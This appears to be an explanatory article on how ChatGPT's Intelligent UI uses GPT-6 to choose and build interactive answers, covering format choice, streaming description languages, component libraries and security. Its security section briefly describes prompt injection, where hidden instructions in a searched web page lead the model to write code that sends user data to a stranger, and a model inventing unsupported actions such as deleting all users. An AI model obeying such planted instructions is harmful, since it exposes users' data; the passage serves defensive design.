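# How ChatGPT's Intelligent UI builds interactive answers with GPT-6

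## What Intelligent UI is and what came before it

Intelligent UI is a feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant, that lets an answer contain charts, diagrams, buttons, forms and small working tools as well as text. OpenAI launched it on October 7, 2026, with GPT-6, the family of AI models that writes the answers. "UI" stands for user interface, the part of a program that a person sees and operates.

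A text answer to a request for a lamb roast lists ingredients for a set number of people, so a cook serving nine instead of six has to multiply every quantity by one and a half. Wheatley reported in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (2026) that at OpenAI's launch briefing, a request of this kind produced a plan with pictures of each dish and a recipe in which the user could change the number of guests and get new quantities. The cooking advice may well be the same in both answers, but with the interactive one the user doesn't have to do the arithmetic. In another demonstration, about putting together a seven-speed bicycle, ChatGPT returned a breakdown of the design with a visual for each main part and a button for reading more about it.

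In the October 7 entry of its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI defines Intelligent UI as ChatGPT's new ability to "combine text, visuals, and interactive elements to fit your question". Examples include side-by-side comparisons, diagrams, and calculators, bill splitters and games that work inside the conversation. ChatGPT can choose the format itself, including plain text. If it answers in text, the user can ask for something more visual or interactive, and ChatGPT will redo the answer. Aarush Selvan, a product manager at OpenAI, explained the feature at the briefing by saying that for planning a recipe or a trip, or for learning something, "the most helpful answers aren't just text".

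### The basic terms

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text one small piece at a time. It can't put a button on a screen itself, but it can write code or some other structured description that ordinary software turns into a button. Generative UI is the general name for using a language model this way to produce a user interface for a single request. In a normal app, a designer lays out the screen in advance and everyone gets the same one.

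OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 works from a library of components, which are ready-made interface parts such as charts, sliders and buttons. The model selects components and fills them with content, so it doesn't have to describe every line and colour. In the lamb roast example, the field for the number of guests might be one component and the ingredient list another. The model would still have to supply the dishes, the amounts, and the rule for adjusting the amounts to the number of guests.

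Streaming means showing an answer piece by piece while the model is still producing it. Text streams well because an unfinished paragraph is still readable. An interface is harder to stream because something like a calculator is of little use until it is finished. GPT-6 in ChatGPT can also start its answer while it is still reasoning or using tools, then add further findings without another prompt, which is easy to confuse with streaming but is a separate feature.

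The GPT-6 models include Sol, Luna and Astra. OpenAI presents Sol and Luna as a pair that balance capability and cost differently. ChatGPT uses Sol for everyday chat on the paid plans and Luna on the Free and Go plans. It uses Astra, which OpenAI introduced as its most intelligent model up to that point, only for the Pro reasoning option, which doesn't support Intelligent UI.

The models are also slightly older than the feature. OpenAI gave a limited set of organizations access to Astra on September 3. On September 22, it added versions of Sol and Luna to Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks, and Codex, the part for programming. The October launch changed the Chat tab but not Work or Codex.

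### Plugins, Sites and generated images

Other ChatGPT features can look much like an Intelligent UI answer. The one most likely to cause confusion is the plugin, a package that can connect ChatGPT to an outside service. OpenAI opened a directory of these connections, then called apps, on December 18, 2025, and replaced it with a plugin directory on July 9, 2026. Since September 29, plugins can also add their own interactive panels, sidebar views and forms. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) described this change as a way for developers to launch "new native experiences" to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

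The company tldraw, which makes a shared drawing board, launched one of these plugins the same day. In *Introducing tldraw for ChatGPT and Codex*, Gilboy (2026) suggests asking for a diagram of how traffic lights work as a first prompt. ChatGPT might well produce a diagram for the same request through Intelligent UI, without a plugin. To use the plugin, the user first installs it and signs in to a tldraw account. The diagram then appears on tldraw's canvas as a file in that account, where teammates can also edit it. People at tldraw designed the canvas and its tools in advance, whereas GPT-6 arranges the interface of an Intelligent UI answer for the question at hand.

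ChatGPT Sites, in public beta since July 9, is closer to Intelligent UI because it also uses a model to build something interactive from a description. A user asks for a dashboard, a project tracker or a small web app, reviews a private preview and then publishes it at its own web address. Unlike Intelligent UI, which produces answers, Sites is for people who set out to make a website, and the result exists outside the conversation.

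ChatGPT Images, which reached version 2.5 on September 8, produces pictures rather than working controls. The user can edit a picture or ask for another version, but can't move a slider in it or change a number to resize a bar in a pictured chart. An answer can still include both pictures and controls. The roast answer, for example, has photographs of dishes and a guest counter that an image model could not have supplied.

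### The steps before October

OpenAI had announced the direction ten months earlier. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote in *The shift from text to more dynamic AI experiences* that ChatGPT was moving "toward a fully generative UI that brings in the right components". The essay describes a new image model as launched "today", which dates it to December 16, 2025, when OpenAI released that version of ChatGPT Images.

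She argued that someone choosing a product wants photographs and specifications side by side, while someone converting a measurement in the kitchen with their hands full wants a result they can read at a glance. Writers had liked canvas, ChatGPT's separate editing space, but it took them out of the conversation, so she promised writing tools inside the chat. The essay describes a product strategy but not how a generative UI would work. OpenAI shipped most of what she listed within six months.

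The table sets out the main steps in 2026, with dates from OpenAI's release notes.

| Date | Feature | What determined the format | What the user could do with it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 | Quick visuals for team statistics, unit conversions and sums | ChatGPT, on everyday questions | Tap highlighted names in the answer for key facts and sources |
| February 19 | Interactive code blocks | A request that involved code | Edit the code; preview diagrams and mini apps |
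| March 10 | Maths and science modules | A fixed list of topics | Change variables and formulas |
| May 28 | Writing blocks in place of canvas | A writing task | Rewrite the text itself |
| June 8 | Interactive charts | The user's request, or ChatGPT | Explore the chart (OpenAI lists no particular controls) |
| August 14 | Quizzes | The user's request | Answer the questions in the chat |
| September 22 | Flashcards | The user's request | Flip, mark and shuffle the cards |

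Of the features that came before Intelligent UI, the March modules felt the most like it to use. A student who asked how PV = nRT works (the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas) could get an explanation along with a module where they could change the inputs and see the result. OpenAI started with more than 70 concepts, including the Pythagorean theorem and lens equations, and aimed them at high school and college students, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Intros Interactive Math and Science Learning Tools for ChatGPT* (2026). Students could change variables and formulas inside a module, but they got no module if they asked about a concept that OpenAI hadn't covered.

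Anthropic, a rival AI company, took a more open approach. Its assistant Claude gained interactive visuals in the same week, as 9to5Mac reported in *ChatGPT and Claude are evolving from chatbots into interactive learning tools*. Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* describes visuals that Claude builds for whatever is under discussion, such as an adjustable compound interest curve or a clickable periodic table. Claude decides when to create one, or the user asks for it. The visuals are temporary and change or disappear as the conversation moves on. Google had introduced the technique before either company, launching its "Generative Interface" with the Gemini 3 model in November 2025. Wheatley found Intelligent UI somewhat reminiscent of Google's version, though more colourful and heavier on graphics.

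In May, OpenAI moved editing into the answer. It withdrew canvas from its then-current GPT-5.5 models and replaced it with writing blocks and code blocks in the chat. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, paid users could keep using canvas for a while through older models. Users can replace every word in a writing block, whereas a maths module lets students adjust only the variables and formulas of one set topic. In June, OpenAI added a full-screen editor for longer documents, which users can save to their file library.

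The June 8 charts matter most for what followed. Users could ask for a bar, line, pie or scatter chart, and ChatGPT might also include one unasked where it made a trend or comparison easier to follow. The October arrangement was similar, but with more formats to choose from.

The late-summer study tools returned to formats that the user asks for by name. To make flashcards, a student names a topic or uploads notes. The student then taps each card to flip it and marks it as known or to practise again. ChatGPT saves the set to the library, so it remains available after the conversation ends, unlike Claude's visuals.

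In an August 21 entry, between those for quizzes and flashcards, OpenAI announced that "interactive content generated by ChatGPT" would start to appear on the web version while it was still being created. This may have meant only quizzes and charts. OpenAI also referred to "interactive experiences" in the same entry, which sounds broader, but did not list them. Either way, ChatGPT was generating and streaming interactive content nearly seven weeks before Intelligent UI had a public name.

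### What was new in October

ChatGPT already had most of the components of Intelligent UI. It had been adding visuals unprompted since January, and since February a user could have it write the code for a small app and run a preview in the chat. But each earlier feature was limited to a list of topics or a type of task, and outside those limits the answer was mostly text.

With GPT-6, the model composes the format for an open range of questions, and it can mix prose with several different elements in one answer. OpenAI's announcements reflect this. Flashcards had their own release note, with instructions on how to ask for them and which marks to tap. The bill splitter appears in the October note only as an example, listed between calculators and games. A group at a restaurant can describe their bill, and the model may produce a bill splitter even if they don't ask for one or know that ChatGPT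 has one.

It is hard to tell from the launch material how wide the range is in practice, because that material consists of OpenAI's description and a few demonstrations that OpenAI picked. It is clearer that the choice of format has moved from the user to the model. A student who asked for flashcards knew to expect flashcards. Under Intelligent UI the model usually chooses, and it can choose badly, such as by showing a chart when a sentence would have been enough or a page of text when the user needed something to adjust.

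## How GPT-6 chooses between plain text and an interactive format

OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 to decide what goes into an answer, how to lay it out and when to make part of it interactive. The Polish launch report *ChatGPT dostał nowy sposób odpowiadania. Tekst przestaje mu wystarczać* (Spider's Web, 2026) says GPT-6 may set out a comparison side by side, use an interactive diagram for something more complicated, or write ordinary text if that works best.

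According to OpenAI's help article *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, interactive elements appear "when useful" and "no special prompt is required". "When useful" is the closest the article comes to a criterion, but it doesn't explain how the model judges usefulness. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026) quotes another OpenAI help article, which promises "the right layout, visuals, and interactivity" for each answer but also gives no criterion for choosing them. Digital Matters and Wheatley both say that simple questions still get text, but neither explains how GPT-6 identifies a simple question.

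OpenAI also says it evaluated the interfaces that GPT-6 generated for clarity, usefulness and completeness. These criteria apply only once an interface exists, so they don't measure whether GPT-6 was right to build one. If someone asks what a mortgage is and GPT-6 responds with a mortgage calculator, a tester could find the calculator clear, useful and complete even though two sentences of text would have served the person better. The same test would miss a text answer that should have been a calculator, because there would be no interface to evaluate. OpenAI hasn't said whether it tested for either mistake.

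OpenAI's help article and release notes leave out several other things, as do the press accounts of the launch:

- The training data. It isn't clear which questions GPT-6 learned from, or who (or what) decided on the right format for each one.
- The reward, meaning the score that training pushes a model to increase. People could have graded the answers, or another model could have, or OpenAI could have used records of what users did.
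- Any threshold, such as how confident GPT-6 has to be that an interface will help. There may be no explicit threshold at all.
- How often GPT-6 chooses wrongly, and in which direction.

The training reward probably has the most influence on which format GPT-6 chooses. A grader who compares two answers for half a minute may well prefer the one with a chart, while someone who asks ChatGPT twenty questions a day could be tired of charts by the end of the week. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 on quick comparisons, the model might favor interactive answers. A penalty for slow answers would make plain text more likely.

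Wheatley wrote that the GPT-6 models were "pretrained on" the component library. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and code. Companies usually teach finer points of behaviour later. The word may just be a reporter's shorthand for "trained". Either way, it describes how GPT-6 learned to produce components such as sliders, which doesn't explain how it learned when to leave them out.

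### A trained choice, a router and a list of triggers

OpenAI could have built the feature in other ways, and they would go wrong in different places.

The simplest method is to check each request against a fixed list of trigger topics or phrases and show the matching module, if there is one. Such a list would have been enough to run the maths and science modules of March 2026. Anyone who has the list can predict what the app will do. But if "split" were on the list, the app would show the same module for requests about splitting a restaurant bill, split infinitives and a split in a political party.

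A router is separate software, often a small model, that processes the request first and selects plain text or an interactive format. It can handle wording its developers didn't anticipate, and they can adjust it without changing the main model, for example by raising the confidence required to choose an interface from 60% to 80%. But a router normally chooses before there is an answer. If someone asks how to get to an island by ferry, the router has to choose without information on whether there is one ferry or nine.

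If the model is trained to choose the format, it doesn't need a separate step to do so. At each point in its answer, a language model assigns a probability to many possible next pieces, and one of these can be the start of a chart or a form. Training raises or lowers that probability for different kinds of question. GPT-6 could begin an answer about ferries with a sentence, find nine of them through a web search, and then lay them out for comparison.

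This flexibility makes the rule hard to inspect. The rule is spread across the model's internal numbers, so there is no list to read. Models also usually pick each piece of an answer with some randomness, so the same question could get a chart one day and a paragraph the next. The choice can also shift when OpenAI changes the model. OpenAI has been moving the Chat tab to an update called GPT-6.2, and the company's help article doesn't mention whether the new version chooses formats differently. Sol and Luna might also choose differently from each other, so a question could get a calculator on a paid plan and a paragraph on a free one.

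OpenAI's statements favour the explanation that GPT-6 learned to choose the format. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 to decide when to use interaction, which would be pointless if a router alone made that decision. OpenAI also wrote in its October release note that ChatGPT "can choose the format automatically", but this is weaker evidence. ChatGPT includes the software around the model, so the statement would also be true if a router made the choice. Mixed answers are stronger evidence. If an answer has two paragraphs, a chart and a form, something has to decide where each one goes, and a router that only sorts requests into text and interface can't do that. OpenAI hasn't ruled out a combination, such as a router that passes a hint to a trained model.

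Some fixed rules apply before the model chooses a format. The Pro option and the older desktop apps for macOS and Windows don't support Intelligent UI. Users can also reduce the visual elements with the "Layout and visuals" setting.

### OpenAI's published guidance on format

OpenAI has published quite detailed advice on when to add an interface in ChatGPT, but it is for outside developers who build plugins. The *UI guidelines* tell them to add one "only when visual interaction improves the workflow" and give four ways to display it.

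| Display mode | When OpenAI recommends it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inline card, which sits in the conversation | One decision, a small amount of structured data, or a self-contained tool such as an audio player | At most two main actions; no tabs; no scrolling inside the card |
| Carousel, a row of cards | A short list of similar things, such as restaurants or events | Three to eight items, each with an image |
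| Full screen | Tasks too rich for one card, such as a map with pins, and browsing through detailed content | Should not reproduce the developer's whole app |
| Picture-in-picture, a floating window | A game, quiz or lesson that runs alongside the conversation | Should respond to what the user types, and close when the session ends |

Under these guidelines, a plugin would show a booking that needs confirming as a card, a choice of five restaurants as a carousel, and a long menu in full screen. Several smaller rules are meant to prevent clutter. For example, developers shouldn't rebuild features that ChatGPT already has, and the text after a card shouldn't repeat the card's contents.

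The bicycle answer, one of OpenAI's own demonstrations, fits these rules badly. Digital Matters describes it as a side view with tabs for the frame, wheels, drivetrain, brakes and cockpit. Under the guidelines, a plugin developer couldn't put five tabs in an inline card and would have to split the content into separate cards or open it in full screen. So GPT-6 doesn't seem to follow the plugin rules on layout strictly, though it could still follow the general principle that an interface has to improve on text.

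The other relevant document is the Model Spec, which covers much more than format. OpenAI calls it its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In a summary of an earlier version, OpenAI described the section "Use appropriate style" as default guidance on formatting and delivery, aimed at "clarity and usability". Its examples were bullet points, code snippets and voice conversations. Users can normally override a default, and the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a general aim of maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. On that principle, GPT-6 should give a plain list to someone who asks for one, even if it would otherwise have drawn a map.

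OpenAI updated the Spec again on August 18, 2026, seven weeks before it launched Intelligent UI. The changes it listed included guidance on teenagers, false premises in questions, and being clear about what a model can do. None of the listed changes concerned formatting, though OpenAI also mentioned some small changes it didn't describe.

Neither the plugin guidelines nor the Model Spec is known to be the rule GPT-6 uses to choose a format. The guidelines are specific enough to serve as that rule, but OpenAI wrote them for people designing plugins. The Spec applies to OpenAI's models, but a goal like clarity is too general to predict whether a given question will get a paragraph or a slider.

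### Six requests

The requests below show what a good choice of format depends on. The suggested formats are judgements, not actual ChatGPT output, and GPT-6 may choose differently.

Plain text suits a question like "What is the capital of Australia?" because the answer is one word, with nothing to adjust or compare. A map could show where Canberra is, but it would slow down someone who only wanted the name. Text isn't always the quickest format, though. Simo listed sports scores among the things people want to take in at a glance, and a small score card, even without controls, can be quicker to read than a sentence with two team names and two numbers.

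**A condolence note.** A user wants to write to a colleague whose father has died. A short draft suits this request better than an interactive form, because the user needs wording and the request has no numerical or spatial structure. A form with a box for the father's name and a slider for warmth might work, but it would be an odd thing to offer someone at that moment. GPT-6 could perhaps accompany the draft with one question about how well the two colleagues know each other. The user will probably change a few words, so the text should be easy to edit, for example in a writing block.

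A loan comparison could suit either plain text or an interactive format. With equal monthly payments, a $20,000 loan at 6% interest over five years costs about $387 a month and $3,199 in total interest. At 7% over three years, it costs about $618 a month and $2,232 in interest. The loan with the higher rate is nearly $970 cheaper overall, if the borrower can afford another $231 a month.

All of that fits in a small table, which is enough if the bank has made two fixed offers and the borrower wants to know which costs less. A calculator becomes useful if the borrower hasn't decided how much to borrow or how quickly to repay, because each change alters the monthly payment and the total interest. To choose a format, the model therefore has to guess whether the numbers are likely to change.

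**A road trip** has a spatial structure. A list of eight stops gives their order, but it doesn't show that the fourth is far off the route or that two others are next to each other. OpenAI's example, as Spider's Web reported it, puts the route on a map with information about places worth a detour. There are usually many possible stops, and travellers tend to add and drop them, so a format they can adjust also helps. But a driver who asks how long it takes to get from Denver to Moab just needs a number.

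**How gears work.** When a gear with 40 teeth drives one with 20, the smaller gear turns twice as fast, in the opposite direction and, ignoring friction, with half the turning force. For an engineer who had forgotten the rule, that sentence would be a full answer. A twelve-year-old might need to see the gears turning to understand "in the opposite direction", and would learn more by changing the number of teeth and watching the speed change. An interactive format suits this question because the answer is both spatial and numerical, and because someone who is learning has a reason to try many values. Spider's Web mentions examples from OpenAI in which users change an input and watch the result, or go through a solution step by step. The subjects include the central limit theorem in statistics and the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about three doors.

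If four people want to split $120 equally, each pays $30, and an interactive bill splitter would only slow them down. A splitter is more useful when five people had dinner, three of them shared a $24 starter and two drank wine. In the one Spider's Web describes, the user enters the people and the dishes, then marks who had what, and the tool divides each dish among those people. The three who shared the starter would each owe $8 for it. Ticking names is also easier than typing out who ate what.

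The two dinners show why a list of topics would choose badly. Both requests are about splitting a bill, and they need opposite formats.

### When an interface saves time

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of format depends on whether the user will change anything. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Say an interface costs 12 extra seconds compared with a text answer, for the longer wait and for finding the controls. With the text answer, every change to an input means a follow-up prompt, which takes 20 seconds to write and get answered. With the interface, a change means moving a slider, which takes 2 seconds. After *n* changes, the user of the text answer has spent 20*n* extra seconds and the user of the interface has spent 12 + 2*n*. The two are equal when

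12 + 2*n* = 20*n*, so *n* = 12/18 ≈ 0.67.

The break-even point is two-thirds of a change, so in practice the interface saves time once the user changes an input. With one change, it takes 14 seconds, compared with 20 for plain text. With three changes, it takes 18 seconds, compared with 60. If the user changes nothing, the interface takes 12 seconds longer than plain text.

But GPT-6 has to choose a format before it knows what the user will do, so an interface saves time across a group of users only if they average more than 0.67 changes each. If half of them change one input and the other half change nothing, the average is 0.5. The interface then takes an average of 13 seconds per person and text takes 10, so text is better for the group, even though the interface is better for every user who changes something.

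An average can also favor the interface when most users are slower with it. Suppose one user in ten makes ten changes and the rest make none. The average is one change per person, and the interface saves 6 seconds per person on average. But nine of the ten users are slower with it, and the whole gain comes from the one who saves nearly three minutes. Whether GPT-6 should show the interface to all ten depends on how much those nine small delays matter.

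The result also depends on the assumptions. Someone who dictates follow-up questions and gets each answer in 8 seconds needs two changes to break even, because 12/(8 − 2) = 2. But the 12 seconds may be too high if the user can read the opening text while the interface loads.

The calculation leaves out errors. A 5% chance of a mistake in the tool that wasted five minutes of the user's time would add an average of 15 seconds to the time the interface takes. The break-even point would rise to (12 + 15)/18 = 1.5, so the user would need to make two changes instead of one. Text answers also contain mistakes, so only the difference between the two error rates should count. OpenAI has published neither rate.

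The calculation also leaves out distraction. People will often move a slider whether or not they need the result. The calculation would count each of those moves as saving 18 seconds over a follow-up prompt, even though the person would never have written one. Playing with the slider is sometimes worthwhile, as with the gears, but sometimes people spend a minute on it when they already have a good answer.

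Users can type a question about anything, an advantage that measuring time doesn't capture. A loan calculator lets a borrower change the amount, the rate and the term, but it has no slider for the risk of losing their job next spring, which may be their real worry. The borrower can still type a question about that under the calculator, but may not think to, because a tool that looks finished seems to cover everything that matters.

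### Needless and missing interfaces

GPT-6 can choose the wrong format by building an interface the user doesn't need, or by writing plain text when the user needs something interactive. The examples of mistakes here are hypothetical, because the launch reports by Wheatley and Spider's Web describe OpenAI's demonstrations, in which the format suits the question.

Suppose someone asks whether yoghurt is safe to eat a week after the date on the pot, and GPT-6 returns a panel with a slider for the fridge temperature, a menu for the type of yoghurt and a coloured dial. The user has to operate the panel, which may fill a phone screen, to get an answer that would have fitted in two sentences. The dial could also make a rule of thumb look like a measurement.

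An unnecessary interface can be insensitive as well as slow. Someone who writes that their dog has died and asks whether they should have noticed sooner doesn't want a timeline of symptoms with checkboxes. The mistake is easy to imagine because the question is partly factual, and a timeline would suit that part quite well.

The harm is harder to notice when ChatGPT leaves out an interface that would have helped. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* begins with the familiar complaint that people read a text explanation, work out which parts apply to them and then have to ask another question. Someone who asks about overpaying a mortgage might get three worked examples, none close to their own loan. They can ask again with their own figures, or ask ChatGPT to turn the answer into a calculator. But a user who doesn't know that ChatGPT can make calculators has no reason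 to ask for one, and may settle for the nearest example.

This makes the two mistakes hard to count fairly. Users can see an unwanted panel and complain about it, but a user who never got a calculator has nothing visible to complain about. If OpenAI adjusted GPT-6 mainly in response to complaints, it would probably end up with too few interfaces. If it relied on how often people touch the controls, it could end up with too many, because people also touch controls they don't need. Studies that show people both versions and ask which they prefer avoid part of this problem.

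An interactive answer can also lack the part the user needs. For example, a borrower deciding whether to repay a loan over three years or five might get a calculator with a slider for the amount but a term fixed at five years. A tester could reasonably rate the calculator as clear, and an automatic count would include it as an interactive answer, but the borrower would still have to type a follow-up question.

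## How the interface is built while the answer is being written

When GPT-6 chooses an interactive format, ChatGPT builds the interface in three stages, according to OpenAI. GPT-6 writes a description of the interface, the same way it writes a paragraph. A compiler, software that translates one kind of code into another, processes the description as it arrives. The app then displays native components, and the first can appear before GPT-6 has finished the answer.

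"Native" usually means that the app draws a button or slider with its own code instead of opening a small web page inside the conversation. A slider drawn this way can match the other sliders on an iPhone, and the same description can produce a different-looking slider in a web browser. OpenAI hasn't published the language GPT-6 writes these descriptions in, the list of components or the compiler's design. Developers of similar systems have published theirs, which show fairly well what such a compiler has to do.

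People in this field use the word "compiler" in two ways. In a blog post on generative UI, Pan (2026) calls the model a "UI compiler" because it turns a conversation into a tree of components, such as a form that contains two fields and a button. OpenAI's compiler is separate software that processes the model's output. It can reject or repair a description that breaks the rules of the language. But if GPT-6 writes a valid description of a loan calculator with the wrong interest rate, the compiler will translate the wrong rate too.

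### Why half a description is hard to display

A language model writes in tokens, small pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. The app receives them in order, so while GPT-6 is still writing, the app has only the first part of the description of the interface. In many structured data formats, text is invalid until the last character arrives.

JSON is probably the most common of these formats. The JSON below describes a bill splitter for three people and is cut off while the model is still writing it. Both this example and the second version further down are invented, because OpenAI's format isn't public.

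```
{"type": "Column", "parts": [
  {"type": "Heading", "text": "Split the bill"},
  {"type": "Names", "people": ["Ana", "Ben", "Chloe"]},
  {"type": "DishList", "dishes": [
    {"type": "Dish", "name": "Pizza", "price": 18},
    {"type": "Dish", "name": "Wine", "price": 2
```

Five brackets are still open. A standard JSON parser (the software that reads the text and works out its structure) would return an error, even though the heading, the names and the pizza are complete. If the app waited for the last bracket, the user would see a blank space until it arrived.

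A developer could also write a parser that closes the open brackets itself. That makes the fragment valid, but its values may still be incomplete. If only the 2 of the wine's $24 price has arrived, the app would briefly show a $2 bottle and then change the price to $24.

A format that puts each part on its own line avoids this:

```
screen = Column(title, people, dishes, totals)
title = Heading("Split the bill")
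people = Names("Ana", "Ben", "Chloe")
dishes = DishList(d1, d2)
d1 = Dish("Pizza", 18)
d2 = Dish("Wine", 2
```

A line break means the line is complete, so the app can use each line as soon as the next one starts. It ignores the last line until its line break arrives.

| Latest line received | What the app could already show |
|---|---|
| `screen` | An empty frame with four spaces, in the right order |
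| `title` | The heading "Split the bill" |
| `people` | The names Ana, Ben and Chloe |
| `dishes` | A list with two blank rows |
| `d1` | Pizza, $18, in the first row |
| `d2`, unfinished | Nothing new; the second row stays blank |

The format also lets a line refer to parts that don't exist yet. The first line refers to `totals` before GPT-6 has described it, so the app can reserve a space for it. Without that space, the totals would push everything below them down the screen when they arrived, possibly while someone was reading.

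Showing a control early is riskier than showing a heading early. If Ben taps the pizza to mark that he ate some, the app has to keep his mark when the wine appears a second later. A total shown before the wine arrives would be too low. The app could leave out the totals until it has every dish, or show the whole splitter with its controls switched off until the description is complete. It also needs a rule for a connection that drops halfway, because the totals would then never appear. OpenAI hasn't said how ChatGPT handles any of these cases.

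### How OpenUI and similar systems work

OpenUI is an open system for generative UI, and it uses a line-by-line language much like the second example. Remote OpenClaw's *OpenUI* lists a component library, a prompt generator and a parser among its main parts. A renderer, the software that draws the result, completes the process. A bill splitter would go through them like this:

1. A developer defines each component in the library. The definition of a dish might require a name, which must be text, and a price, which must be a number. This list of requirements is a schema. The developer also writes the code that draws a dish on the screen.
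2. The prompt generator turns the library into instructions for the model. These cover the rules of the language, what each component accepts, and how to write so that the interface can appear in stages.
3. The model writes its description, and the parser reads each line as it arrives, adds it to the tree of components and checks it against the schema. A dish with the price "about twenty" would fail the check.
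4. The renderer draws the components that have arrived so far.

OpenUI's language is also compact. Its developers compared it with two JSON-based formats on seven kinds of interface, and in the best case it used 67% fewer tokens. At that rate, an interface that takes 300 tokens in JSON would take about 100, and a model that writes 100 tokens a second would finish it in about one second instead of three.

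JSON can work too, if developers arrange it differently. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI applications, documents a format called json-render. In the JSON bill splitter above, each dish is inside a list, which is inside a column. In json-render, all the components are side by side in one collection, each with an ID, and the column lists the IDs of its parts. The text has only a few levels of brackets, however many layers the interface has, so a parser can pick out the finished components more easily.

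LangChain's documentation also covers A2UI, a specification from Google that developers can use in two ways. With a fixed schema, they arrange the components in advance and the model supplies the data. With a dynamic schema, a second model generates the whole interface from the conversation, including the layout. ChatGPT's maths modules from March 2026 seem closer to the fixed kind, since a student could change the variables in the ideal gas law module but always got the same module. Intelligent UI seems closer to the dynamic kind, though OpenAI says GPT-6 writes the interface itself and doesn't mention a second model.

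GPT-6 may also differ from OpenUI in how it learns what is in the library. An OpenUI application describes the library in the prompt, so the model can use a new component the same day developers add it, but it has to process those instructions with every request. If GPT-6 learned the library in training, as Wheatley reported, it doesn't need the instructions, but it might need more training to use a new component well.

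OpenAI could combine the two by training the model on the basic components and listing newer ones in the prompt. Prompt caching, which stores the model's work on a piece of text and reuses it when the same text comes up again, would make the list cheap. Huxiu's *聊天框的终结，OpenAI向12亿用户下放GPT-6* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, says OpenAI's improved caching can cut the price of cached text to a tenth of what it was. A component list of 3,000 tokens, the same for every user, would then cost about as much as 300. Huxiu mentions the saving to explain how OpenAI can afford to give GPT-6 to free users, so it isn't evidence that ChatGPT keeps its component list in the prompt.

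### Choosing from a library or writing web code

A model can make an interface without a component library by writing HTML for the content, CSS for the appearance and JavaScript for the behaviour. Google's generative UI system for Gemini works this way. The choice between using a library and writing code from scratch affects how fast the interface appears, how closely it matches the rest of the app, what it can do and how safe it is.

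A component library is usually faster because the model has less to write. Suppose the model writes 100 tokens a second, and a complete bill splitter takes 200 tokens as a list of components and 3,000 as a web page. The list would take two seconds to write and the web page would take 30. These numbers are made up, but a large gap is realistic because the web page has to include styling and logic that the library already provides.

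Free code is also harder to show in stages. A browser can display half a page of HTML, but it can't run half a JavaScript function. In *Under the Hood*, Parth (2026) describes how RapidNative, a product that generates mobile app components from prompts, shows a preview while the model is still writing. The system includes a parser for incomplete code, a temporary set of files that updates in small batches, and a bundler (the software that assembles code into a working program) that can handle invalid code. Another part keeps the process going if the user's phone goes to sleep. Parth is writing about the company's own product and has a reason to make the engineering sound impressive, but any system that shows free code in stages has to deal with unfinished code.

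Interfaces built from a library are also more consistent. Buttons can have the same shape and behaviour in every answer, and they can all work with screen readers, the software that reads a screen aloud to blind users. When the model writes its own code instead, it may get these details right in some answers but not in others.

But a library doesn't standardise the words. Pan describes a model that collects a shipping address with a six-field form instead of three more rounds of questions. The form works, but no copywriter or tester has checked the label on its button, because the model wrote it just then for that user. Pan adds that the team's automated tests cover text answers but not arrangements of components. A company in that position could test its library thoroughly and still know little about the interfaces its users get.

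The main advantage of free code is that it can produce interfaces a component library doesn't cover. If the library has no component for a family tree or a guitar chord, the model has to use something else, such as a table, or answer in text. A forum post, *Capability-Based Generative User Interfaces Using the WebAssembly Component Model*, argues that fixed sets of components lead to designs that suit everyone a little and leave out unusual needs. The post's demonstration takes a middle route between free code and a fixed library. The app loads new components while it is running, limits what each one can access, and cleans their HTML and CSS before displaying them.

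Games are the hardest of OpenAI's examples to explain with a library. A calculator needs number fields and a formula, and a bill splitter needs a rule for dividing each dish among the people who shared it, but a game can need rules that no component developer has thought of. Perhaps the library has a few game templates that GPT-6 fills in. The description language might instead let GPT-6 write small pieces of logic, which would help explain why OpenAI calls the next stage a compiler. Or GPT-6 might use the library for most things and write ordinary code for the rest. If ChatGPT could build a working game with new and unusual rules, that would rule out the templates, but it wouldn't show which of the other two explanations was right.

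Security is the strongest argument for a library. When a model writes JavaScript, the app runs code that nobody has reviewed. Hidden instructions in a web page that the model read during a search could lead it to write code that sends the user's data to a stranger. Developers therefore run such code in a sandbox, an isolated space with limited access to the rest of the app and the internet.

With a component library, the model doesn't have to write any code. In Hashbrown, another system for building generated interfaces, the model picks components from a catalogue and fills in their contents. The application provides the code that draws the components and responds when a user taps one. The model can include a "delete" button only if a developer has made one.

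The app still has to check what the model writes. *Designing Generative UI Systems*, an essay on the engineering of generated interfaces, lists what goes wrong when a developer simply displays whatever comes back:

- The model invents a component. In the essay's example, it asks for a "RevenueHeatMap3D" that doesn't exist.
- It adds an action that the rest of the system doesn't support, such as deleting all users.
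- It nests components so deeply, or puts them inside themselves, that the app slows down or crashes.
- The interface goes out of date. The user changes a filter or new data comes in, and the interface still shows the old situation.

A compiler can catch the invented component by looking it up in the library and the invalid action by comparing it with a list of permitted ones. It can also stop at a set depth. Checking the description doesn't help with an outdated interface, because the description was correct when the model wrote it. The app needs a way to update an interface it has already displayed.

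Components that are safe individually can also form an unsafe interface. A form made of ordinary text fields can ask for a password. A picture component that accepts any web address can leak private data included in the address, because the app contacts that address to fetch the picture. The risk grows if the interface can act on other systems. Dai Kun, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Huxiu that companies should worry less about a wrong answer than about a model that can generate an interface, call other systems and carry out operations. For example, a wrong date can do more harm in a booking form connected to an airline than in a chart, because the user could end up with a ticket they can't use.

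### Starting to answer before the thinking ends

Streaming shortens the wait once the model has started to write its answer. But a model that reasons first can keep the user waiting much longer before it starts writing, while it works through the problem and perhaps searches the web. According to OpenAI's October 7 release note, GPT-6 can shorten this earlier wait by starting its answer before it has finished thinking or searching.

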